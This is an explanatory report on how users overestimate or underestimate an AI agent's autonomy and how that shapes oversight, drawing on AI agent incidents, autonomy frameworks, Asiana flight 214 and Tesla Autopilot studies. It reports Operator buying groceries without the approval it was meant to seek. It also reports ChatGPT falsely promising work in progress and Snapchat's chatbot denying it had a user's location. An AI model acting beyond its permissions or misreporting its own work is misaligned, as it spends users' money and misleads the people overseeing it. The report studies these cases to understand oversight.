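# When Users Misjudge How Independently an AI Agent Acts, and What That Does to Oversight

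## What it means to misjudge an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools (running code, sending messages, buying things) toward a goal a user has set. People who give work to an agent have beliefs about what it will do alone, when it will ask, and who is making the decisions. Those beliefs can affect whether they watch the agent, step in or go along with it, and people often overestimate or underestimate how independently it acts.

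In TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, an editor describes uploading nine photographs of printed tables, with roughly 250 entries, and asking ChatGPT for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT promised a download link in its next message. An hour later he asked how much longer it would take, was told "About 2–3 hours", and started watching a television series. ChatGPT had produced nothing by the next day because, in the ordinary chat mode he was using, it did no work after a reply ended. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* describes a Reddit user who also believed ChatGPT was working between replies and waited 16 days for a 700-page illustrated children's book that did not exist.

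Geoffrey Fowler made the opposite mistake with Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes how he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", gave it his logins for grocery services and walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his phone showed that he had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. He had good reason to expect Operator to check with him first, because OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that it "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI later told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

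The editor overestimated the autonomy of a system, believing that it handled more on its own than it did. Fowler's error was underestimation, which means believing that a system does or decides less on its own than it does. Although their errors were opposite, both overseers left.

### Granted, exercised and perceived autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean several things here, and the egg purchase makes sense only if we keep them separate. Granted autonomy is what an agent's settings and instructions allow it to do without asking. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action, before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users can switch off all of these prompts with one setting. Exercised autonomy is what an agent actually does and decides between one point of human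 involvement and the next. Perceived autonomy is what the user believes the agent does and decides without human involvement.

Fowler's belief matched the granted autonomy. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before buying, and he believed it. But Operator exercised more autonomy than that rule allowed, so a user can read the documentation, believe it, and still underestimate how independently the agent acts.

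Exercised autonomy is hard to measure, even for the company that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concedes that time is a poor proxy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. A few months later, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead used a model to count decisions in the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt set off around ten actions. Claude Code users who think they are the ones deciding are therefore mostly right about the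 plan, but they misjudge how much of the execution the agent decides.

Users can perceive an agent as autonomous even when they know how it works. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, agents with memory and scheduled wake-ups that can message a user who has not written to them. After a wake-up that one participant had programmed herself, her agent looked up a school she had once mentioned with regret. She knew what had triggered the search but still said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The researchers also read the code of twelve open-source agent projects, without running it, and found that a limit such as "do not repeat an offer the user has declined" may be enforced by program code, stated only in a written instruction to the model, or absent. These cases look alike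 in conversation, so a user who has seen an agent hold back ten times still knows little about whether anything requires it to do so.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its competence, meaning how well it does a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-scoped work. The TechRadar editor was roughly right about ChatGPT's competence but wrong about its autonomy. It did eventually transcribe his tables, but one page at a time, with him present for each page. The Claude Code data seem to show the same gap on a larger scale. The longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic infers from this that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

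Some research on agent failures defines its categories partly by what the user believed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve overlapping types. The most common, with 261 incidents, is the "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Examples include Fowler's eggs and a case where Snapchat's chatbot denied having a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The coders worked from press reports and avoided inferring anyone's state of mind, and incident repositories collect what journalists found worth reporting, so the 261 figure can't be read as a count of misjudged agents.

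### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. This is close to granted autonomy. They divide it into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Graded scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank made for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

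| User's role | What the agent does | What oversight consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and drives the work | Directing the work and judging each suggestion before it takes effect |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks alongside the user | Editing the plan, following progress, taking over any task at will |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Giving feedback, pausing the agent, requesting changes; often no way to take over directly |
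| Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Choosing in advance which actions need approval, then judging each request |
| Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reading activity logs, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

The consultant here is the user, not the agent. Oversight changes most in character when the user goes from consultant to approver. If the user requests a report on the economic effects of generative AI, the agent may ask a consultant what the report should look like. With an approver, it picks a format (a casual bulleted document, in the paper's example) and asks for approval. The user still has the final say, but on a decision the agent has already framed.

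An autonomy level describes how an agent is designed, which may not match the behaviour a user sees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang class OpenAI's Operator as a collaborator-level agent, yet at the Instacart checkout it left its user in the position of an observer. Their proposed test for assigning levels doesn't fully solve this problem either. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, until the agent passes a fixed accuracy threshold. An agent that fails alone because it lacks skill could get the same level as one that fails alone because it stops to wait for permission, which mixes competence back into a scale meant to exclude it.

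Agents can also fail at lower levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues found all twelve of their failure types both where users took part in each contribution and where the agent led. The levels differed in how much a person could see, stop or undo by the time something had gone wrong.

### Oversight and its lapses

Oversight means monitoring an agent closely enough to notice trouble, intervening when needed to stop, correct or redirect it, and judging its proposals instead of simply accepting them. Deference means going along with what an agent does or proposes without judging it independently. Deference can be reasonable, since Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow that a user's involvement with some very complex material may add errors the agent would have avoided on its own.

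Other terms describe ways oversight decays. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Psychologists have studied it in laboratory experiments. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that people expect to work. Rubber-stamping is routinely approving decisions without the scrutiny that approval is supposed to involve, and it is the characteristic risk of the approver's role. A person can do it while paying full attention to something else, which is one reason a log full of approvals is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the decisions.

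A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about what a system does, how it does it, and when it fails. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This mental model is useful until the agent departs from the plan. Calibration is how closely a user's beliefs about a system match its behavior. A user can be well calibrated about an agent's competence but poorly calibrated about its autonomy, or the reverse.

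### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and nobody checks everything. The decision can be put as a small calculation. A check pays if

(chance of a harmful step) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > (cost of checking).

Suppose a step would take the user 500 minutes to repair if it went wrong, and a 2-minute check catches 80% of problems. If the true chance of harm is 2%, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes of repair, four times as long as it takes. A user who believes the chance is 0.2% expects the check to save only 0.8 minutes and, given that belief, sensibly skips it. Skipping it loses that user a net average of 6 minutes per step, or ten hours over a hundred such steps.

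In this example, checking is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5%. The true chance is 2%, so a user who estimates it at 1% or 10% is wrong but still checks. A mistaken estimate changes what the user does only if it falls below 0.5%. Large errors can therefore leave behaviour unchanged, while a small error can change it if the true chance is close to the break-even point. Survey evidence that users are badly miscalibrated is not enough to show that they oversee agents badly.

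The other terms matter as much. If the user catches only one problem in ten, the check is worth 1 minute and a perfectly calibrated user will skip it. That user will also skip a check that takes 10 minutes, even at the original catch rate. People may also misjudge how good their checks are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents ran tests and reviewed the results but did not make the particular check that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their detection of defects varied considerably. The TechRadar editor checked after an hour by asking ChatGPT how the work was going, which had almost no chance of catching the problem.

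Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version of this calculation. Their worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort *s* to put into verifying the result. The gain from verifying, which they call the verification surplus, is

(1 − a) × [(b + l) × w − C] × φ(s) − V(s).

Here *a* is the AI's chance of success and *w* the worker's own, *b* is the worker's benefit from success and *l* the loss from failure, *C* is the cost of redoing the task by hand, φ(*s*) is the chance that effort *s* detects an error, and *V*(*s*) is the cost of that effort. The formula has the same structure. It multiplies the chance of an error by the value of catching it and the chance of catching it, then subtracts the cost of checking.

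In one variant, the worker acts on a wrong belief about *a*. The true value is 0.65, but the worker believes it is either 0.7 or 0.6. With the paper's default values (*b* = 8, *l* = 6, *w* = 0.75) and a redoing cost of 2.5, detecting errors with certainty would be worth 2.8 units before subtracting effort. A worker who overestimates the AI puts this value at 2.4, and one who underestimates it puts it at 3.2. The wrong belief therefore changes how skilled a worker must be before verifying seems worthwhile. On the paper's scale of verification ability, the threshold is about 0.18 for a worker with the correct belief, 0.21 for one who overestimates the AI, and 0.16 for one who underestimates it. Workers with an ability between 0.18 and 0.21 would verify if they judged the AI correctly, but they don't verify at all if they overestimate it by five points. Across the whole range of workers, Huang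 and colleagues find that overestimation leads more workers to delegate without verifying and makes more workers' output worse from the institution's point of view. Underestimation leads more workers to do the work manually, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

The paper's main result holds even when workers have no wrong beliefs about the AI. In the default setting, the institution loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does (12 versus 6), so a worker who knows the AI's exact success rate may still check less than the institution would want. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate the size of the effect in any real workplace. Still, when someone fails to check an AI's work, this difference in losses is a possible explanation other than a wrong belief about the AI.

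The belief that varies in this model, however, is about the AI's competence, not its autonomy. The worker hands over a task and the AI returns a right or wrong output, but the equations don't include actions the AI might take along the way, such as buying eggs. The model could include autonomy by splitting the chance of a harmful step into the chance that the agent acts without asking and the chance that such an action does harm. Suppose the agent does something unasked in 20% of tasks and 10% of those actions are harmful, which gives the 2% from before. One user thinks the agent almost always asks, and puts the first number at 2%. Another knows it acts unasked but trusts its judgment, and puts the second number at 1%. Both users estimate the overall risk at 0.2%, and neither checks. Although they behave the same way, the first user needs to learn how often the agent acts without asking,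 while the second already knows this and needs to learn how often those actions do harm.

### Why the direction of the error does not settle its effect

Users who overestimate an agent's autonomy might supervise it either less or more closely, and so might users who underestimate it. This is because the things an agent might do unasked include precautions as well as risks. It might run tests, notice its own mistakes and come back with a question. It might also spend money, or delete files that nobody meant it to touch, as several agents have done.

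Overestimating an agent's autonomy can make a user either less watchful or more so. A user who wrongly believes that a coding agent tests every change before handing it over might put the chance of harm at 0.2% and not check the work. Another who wrongly believes that the same agent can push its changes to the live website might put the chance at 5%, value a check at 20 minutes and watch closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, describes a similar watchful response in one participant, who had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The stories may have left that person with either an exaggerated or an accurate picture.

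Underestimating an agent's autonomy can also either reduce or increase oversight. A user who believes "It only does what I say" may walk away from the computer, as Fowler did, reasoning that an agent that takes no initiative can do no harm the user hasn't ordered. But a user with the same belief may instead feel obliged to micromanage, spelling out each step and inspecting each result. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a drawback of this, saying that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

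Users who overestimate an agent's autonomy may neglect oversight or become more vigilant, and users who underestimate it may neglect oversight or micromanage. The direction of the error is therefore not enough to predict its effect. Reasoning from the definitions alone is little help in predicting which effect occurs, or how often the belief makes any difference, but cases from aviation, driving, coding, data analysis and law can test both.

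The test is hard to apply because an operator's inattention does not establish what the operator believed about the system. Explaining inattention before an accident by a belief that the system was in control is circular if the inattention is the only evidence of that belief. Habit can produce the same inattention. Another practitioner in the interview study worried about permission requests at first and worried less as similar ones kept arriving, but showed no sign of having changed any view about what the agent did alone. Workload, a poor display or an employer who rewards speed can also make operators inattentive. A case helps identify a misjudgment only to the extent that there is evidence of people's beliefs independent of their behaviour, and a record of what the system was doing at the time.

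## Asiana flight 214 and the laboratory study of automation bias

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. Its autothrottle, which moves the engine controls to hold a speed the pilots have chosen, had stopped controlling speed 77 seconds earlier, but the three pilots in the cockpit thought it was still doing so. All three survived and told investigators what they had expected the autothrottle to do, and the flight recorders preserved what it did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

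### How the plane lost its speed

The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain training on the 777. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them in the 777. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a first officer watched from a third seat. The day was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides pilots down at the correct angle was out of service. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the trainee had never attempted an approach without that signal in a 777 outside a simulator, and that he felt stressed about it.

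Five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the plane to the altitude the pilot has set. But less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if he had to abandon the landing. The plane was now at about 1,550 feet, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward to begin a climb. About three seconds later, the trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle.

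Pulling the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. Cox, who was the NTSB's operational factors investigator for the accident, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle, which older models required. Nobody noticed the word HOLD, which appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, with a green box around it for ten seconds.

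The crew then nearly restored speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors (which display steering guidance) and then turning one back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held the target of 137 knots. But the instructor turned off the trainee's flight director and left his own on.

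Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the NTSB's timeline of what followed. The main points of the last 35 seconds were these:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The trainee calls for the landing checklist |
| 30 | about 400 | 134 | The instructor says that the plane is on the glide path |
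| 19 | 219 | 122 | Four red lights beside the runway show that the plane is well below it |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | An alert chimes |
| 7 | about 90 | 110 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The stall warning is active and the engines are still gaining power |

At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly on target, but only because it was passing through the target speed as it fell. The plane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700, and its engines were at idle. Under Asiana's rules, either problem was reason to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. The NTSB considered the decision to continue a departure from the rules but not unusual in practice, because pilots across the industry continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. That habit explains the crew's decision at least as well as any belief about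 the autothrottle does.

### What the pilots believed

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working" and would hold the selected speed whenever it was on. He thought that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle would take over again as soon as the pilot let go. He also counted on a backup called "wakeup", which engages the autothrottle automatically when speed falls too low. Wakeup does not work in HOLD. According to Cox, all three pilots said shortly after the accident that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself.

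Pilots who have just crashed a plane have a reason to say that they trusted the equipment, and they may also misremember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The interviews with other Asiana pilots are therefore better evidence. Investigators described the same sequence of actions and asked what the autothrottle would do. One instructor captain predicted that the levers would advance once the pilot released them, another didn't know, and two gave the right answer. A simulator instructor who had trained Asiana's pilots since 2006 learned that HOLD removed the low-speed protection only when Boeing updated a manual in 2012. Investigators asked these people directly, so their beliefs don't have to be inferred from how closely they watched an airspeed display.

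The misunderstanding extended beyond Asiana. Robert Sumwalt, a Board member who dissented in part from its report, pointed to a US Federal Aviation Administration test pilot who flew a Boeing 787 in 2010. The 787's autothrottle has essentially the same logic as the 777's, and the test pilot, who had 500 hours in the 777, was alarmed when it did not maintain speed. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787 manuals. Sumwalt said nothing was done for the 777, although the simulator instructor had learned of the exception from the 2012 update to the 777 manual.

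Training had helped produce the belief. The simulator sessions demonstrated wakeup without showing the exception, and the slides did not mention it. One ground instructor had run into the exception several times and warned his students about it, including the accident pilot, but he called it an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the system to work that way. Despite this warning, the pilot expected the autothrottle to hold his speed on the approach.

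The crew overestimated the autothrottle's autonomy, as this report uses the term for agents. The autothrottle was competent enough, since it would have held 137 knots in speed mode. The pilots had given it control of speed by arming it, but the trainee unknowingly took that control back when he pulled the levers. Like the TechRadar editor waiting for his spreadsheet, he thought a system was working when it was doing nothing.

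### Mode error and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is wrong in its current mode. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, examines these errors in automated cockpits. A simple device changes mode only when its operator tells it to. An automated cockpit can also change mode as a side effect of another action, or because the plane reaches a certain altitude, so pilots have to keep track of changes they didn't order. Pilots who lose track may take the wrong action or fail to step in when they should, and Sarter and Woods count both as mode errors.

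The crew of Asiana 214 made both kinds of error. The trainee selected flight level change to descend, but with the target altitude set to 3,000 feet, the mode commanded a climb. He and his colleagues then left the thrust levers at idle, which would have been harmless in speed mode.

Woods and Sarter call it an "automation surprise" when automation does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. The trainee could feel and see the unexpected climb, and he reacted within about three seconds. HOLD produced no movement, and until the speed had fallen noticeably, the only sign of it was one word on a crowded display. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's view that pilots often miss mode changes on that display, "especially those that are unexpected". Pilots may need months of flying to learn such details. In Rosenkrans's article, William Bramble, the NTSB's senior human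 performance investigator, cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown with it for about three months.

### How much the belief explains

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and a late go-around. It listed as contributing factors the automation's complexity and poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, poor communication, the trainee's inadequate preparation for visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

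The false belief directly affected two of the four. It led the trainee to disable speed control without knowing, and it gave the pilots less reason to look at the airspeed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. Bramble considered the second effect the main reason for this delay, because "expectancy drives visual scanning". In its more cautious formal findings, the NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, without ranking them.

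After the first 17 seconds, the belief explains much less. At about 200 feet, the instructor saw that the speed was around 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. The plane was then about 18 seconds from impact, and tests indicated that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the ground. He therefore had about seven seconds to act, but he pushed the levers forward four seconds too late. The NTSB attributed this delay to surprise, nonstandard communication and role confusion. According to Bramble, each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around, so they also misjudged what a colleague would do on his own.

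Asiana put more of the blame on the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reported that the airline conceded its pilots had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that the autothrottle's design was at fault and that the system should have warned them of the sharp loss of speed. The plane had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruising flight. It sounded 11 seconds before impact, the last moment at which a go-around would probably have worked.

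### Experiments with imperfect aids

Accident investigators cannot rerun an approach with a rested crew, or with one that understands HOLD mode, but psychologists have varied some of these conditions in simulators.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied. But when monitoring was the only task,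 both groups detected failures very efficiently.

The second result, that people monitored steady automation poorly only when they had other work to do, matters for Asiana 214 because the crew had a lot of other work. Just before the plane passed 500 feet, they were asking for permission to land, and just after, the instructor was finishing the landing checklist while the trainee tried to slow the descent.

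*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. All of them had instruments that were always right. Half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments showed all the information needed to catch its mistakes.

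When the computer failed to flag an event, participants who had it responded only 59% of the time, while the group without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. Missing something because an aid has not flagged it is an error of omission. Participants also made errors of commission, in which they followed a recommendation that contradicted their training and their instruments.

This experiment has a comparison group, which an accident investigation lacks. The unaided students managed to watch the same gauges while flying the same simulator, so the task was not simply too hard. But the comparison covers only the moments when the computer was wrong, and a full assessment of the computer's value would also have to include the moments when it was right.

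*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from what the automation seems to be handling. They may stop looking at other evidence, or look at it without taking it in, which would help explain why someone follows a recommendation that a visible gauge contradicts. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts and novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably removes them.

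### What the experiments say about perceived autonomy

None of these experiments varied what people believed the automation would do on its own. Parasuraman and colleagues varied its reliability, which is a matter of competence. Their participants knew that the automation was meant to detect malfunctions and that they had to back it up, so they could understand the division of labour correctly and still monitor badly. For some of them, the automation's reliability was constantly low, so an inflated opinion of it seems unlikely to explain the whole effect either.

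The omission errors in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues come closer to a misjudgment of autonomy. Students who stopped watching a gauge may have assumed that the computer would alert them without being asked. But they may equally have known that it sometimes gave no alert and been busy with something else. The experiment compared people with and without an aid, so it can't separate these explanations. Errors of commission have even less to do with perceived autonomy, because the computer only recommended an action, and the student's task was to judge that advice and act.

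Mosier and colleagues provide the closest evidence on who pilots thought was in charge. They tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automation failures. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. However, the experimenters' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the correlation does not show that making pilots feel more accountable would lead them to check more.

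In a direct test, researchers would give all participants the same automation and workload, but tell only half that the automation stops controlling speed after a pilot moves the levers. If the informed half looked at the airspeed sooner, the difference would be due to what they believed about the automation. Bramble's explanation of the crash predicts this result. The attention account predicts that some neglect of the airspeed would remain even among the informed participants.

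### Skill and readiness to take over

Another explanation requires no false belief. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the routine work in industrial plants could worsen the problems of the human operator who remained responsible for abnormal conditions. Skills fade without use, and the more reliable the automation, the less practice the operator gets. People are also bad at watching for events that rarely happen. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual is going on, which may call for more skill than the routine work did.

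Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Bramble pointed out that the mental skills for flying an approach can fade without practice, because pilots with precise guidance seldom have to work out whether they are too high. The trainee also did not adjust the trim, which would have spared him from holding the control column in position. Bramble thought this might be a habit from the Airbus A320, which the trainee had flown without trimming by hand. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed, so the few extra pounds needed as the plane slowed were hard to feel. A pilot with more manual practice might have felt the change even while believing that the autothrottle was on.

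The NTSB concluded that more manual flying in training would most likely have helped the trainee recognise the falling speed and add power. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked Asiana to change its automation policy accordingly. Correcting the pilots' mental model would not have given them this practice, though it might have made them look at the airspeed earlier.

### Whether "complacency" blames people for sensible choices

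Bramble called the crew's poor monitoring "automation overreliance". Alberdi et al. (2009) object to such terms because they may reflect a misunderstanding of why people miss things. Several mechanisms can produce the same apparent over-reliance, and the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) more broadly criticises safety specialists for treating variation in how people work as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without people's ability to adapt.

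Attention is also limited. Someone watching four instruments should look less often at one that rarely fails, and will therefore sometimes miss a failure there. Such a miss is not evidence of complacency. Calling operators complacent only because they failed to notice something just restates that they failed to notice it.

The usual reply is that operators are complacent only if they checked less often than they should have, given their other tasks and the consequences of a failure. By that standard, the students' 59% is suggestive but incomplete evidence, because when an aid is nearly always right, it may be reasonable to watch the gauges less and accept some misses. The Asiana crew is easier to judge. Between 500 and 219 feet, the plane lost almost a knot of speed per second. Checking the airspeed takes perhaps a second, and a failure could have destroyed the aircraft and killed everyone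 on board, so even a very small chance that the autothrottle was not holding speed made checking worthwhile.

The trainee, though, thought this chance was practically zero, so looking at the runway lights was a reasonable use of his attention, especially since he feared that four red lights would make him fail his training flight. On this view, where he looked was less at fault than his belief and the manuals and training that left it uncorrected. Cox holds the crew to a stricter standard, arguing that their first job was to correct the plane's path and speed whatever the autothrottle was doing, and that they needed a plan in case their assumption was wrong.

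### Evidence from recent AI

Errors of commission also occur with AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave wrong suggestions to radiologists reading mammograms, which significantly reduced their accuracy at every level of experience. The study extends the earlier result from students in a simulator to specialists doing familiar work. Both experiments concern the quality of a system's recommendations, not what the system does unasked.

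Lapses are harder to classify with agents. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed the hidden fault were still monitoring, and more attention to the tests they were already running would not have helped. The study is therefore weak evidence that 1990s-style complacency carries over to agents, though it suggests that an overseer can fail without being complacent.

The older experiments may also understate how hard it is to monitor systems whose reliability changes without notice. Unlike the Asiana crew, who had the word HOLD displayed in front of them, operators of the automation Tan et al. describe get no signal when it degrades. They must infer the change from a few scattered errors while carrying on with their own task.

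## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who thought the car drove itself

A partial driving system steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over whenever the system can't handle a situation. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist all work this way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, explains the standard engineering scale in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). The scale runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself in all conditions. These three systems are at Level 2, and the driver may stop watching the road only at Level 3 or above.

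The versions of Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist that researchers studied required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel essentially all the time. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera checks that they are facing the road.

Drivers can overestimate a system like Autopilot by thinking that nobody needs to watch it. They can also know that they have to watch it, but think that the car would brake for a truck crossing its path. Surveys that measure only one of these beliefs can mislead readers about the other.

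### What the names suggest

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, without a brand or description, and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figures were 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Super Cruise, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

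The names were randomly assigned, so they must account for most of the gap. But few of these drivers had ever used a Level 2 system, so the survey measured what a name suggests to people without that experience rather than what owners believe after a year of driving. Tesla disputed the findings, and Digital Trends reported that the company cited its own research.

For IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), researchers surveyed about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems. They asked, among other things, whether the users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The two surveys rank the systems differently:

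| System | Hands-free driving allowed | Strangers who thought it safe, from the name | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | No | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | No | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | Yes, on certain highways | 27% | 53% |

Of the three systems, Super Cruise has the name that least suggests self-driving but the most relaxed users, so the name can't be the main explanation for their attitude. Better candidates are its design, which allows hands-free driving, and its television advertisements, which showed drivers clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise owners were also men over 50, while ProPILOT Assist had about as many female owners as male ones.

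The question is also ambiguous, because someone who is "comfortable treating" a car as self-driving may believe that it can drive itself, or may know that it can't and not worry much about the risk.

### One car under two names

The aviation research lacked an experiment that kept the automation the same and changed only what people had learned about it. Singer and Jenness (2020) came close to one in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and put them all in the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, after covering its logos.

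Half of the drivers learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed what the system could do and showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head. Both versions gave the same safety information and contained nothing false. The drivers got this training from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. They then answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them.

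All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to pay attention to the road at all times, even with their hands off the wheel. But the two groups differed in what they thought the car would handle. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane, and in all eight the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would act to avoid the collision. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system didn't respond to vehicles beside the car, but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group did.

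The AutonoDrive group also kept both hands away from the wheel more of the time than the DriveAssist group (88% compared with 77%), and their feet away from the pedals more of the time (70% compared with 54%). Super Cruise permits this, so these figures are a sign of confidence rather than misuse. Singer and Jenness did not report where the drivers were looking.

About halfway through the drive, the system handed back control without notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a short summary of the study, lists this gap among its key findings. But the groups did not differ significantly in the full report's statistical test, which used a four-second cutoff (p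 = 0.22). The test was also rough because researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some drivers may have been waiting for the researcher to speak.

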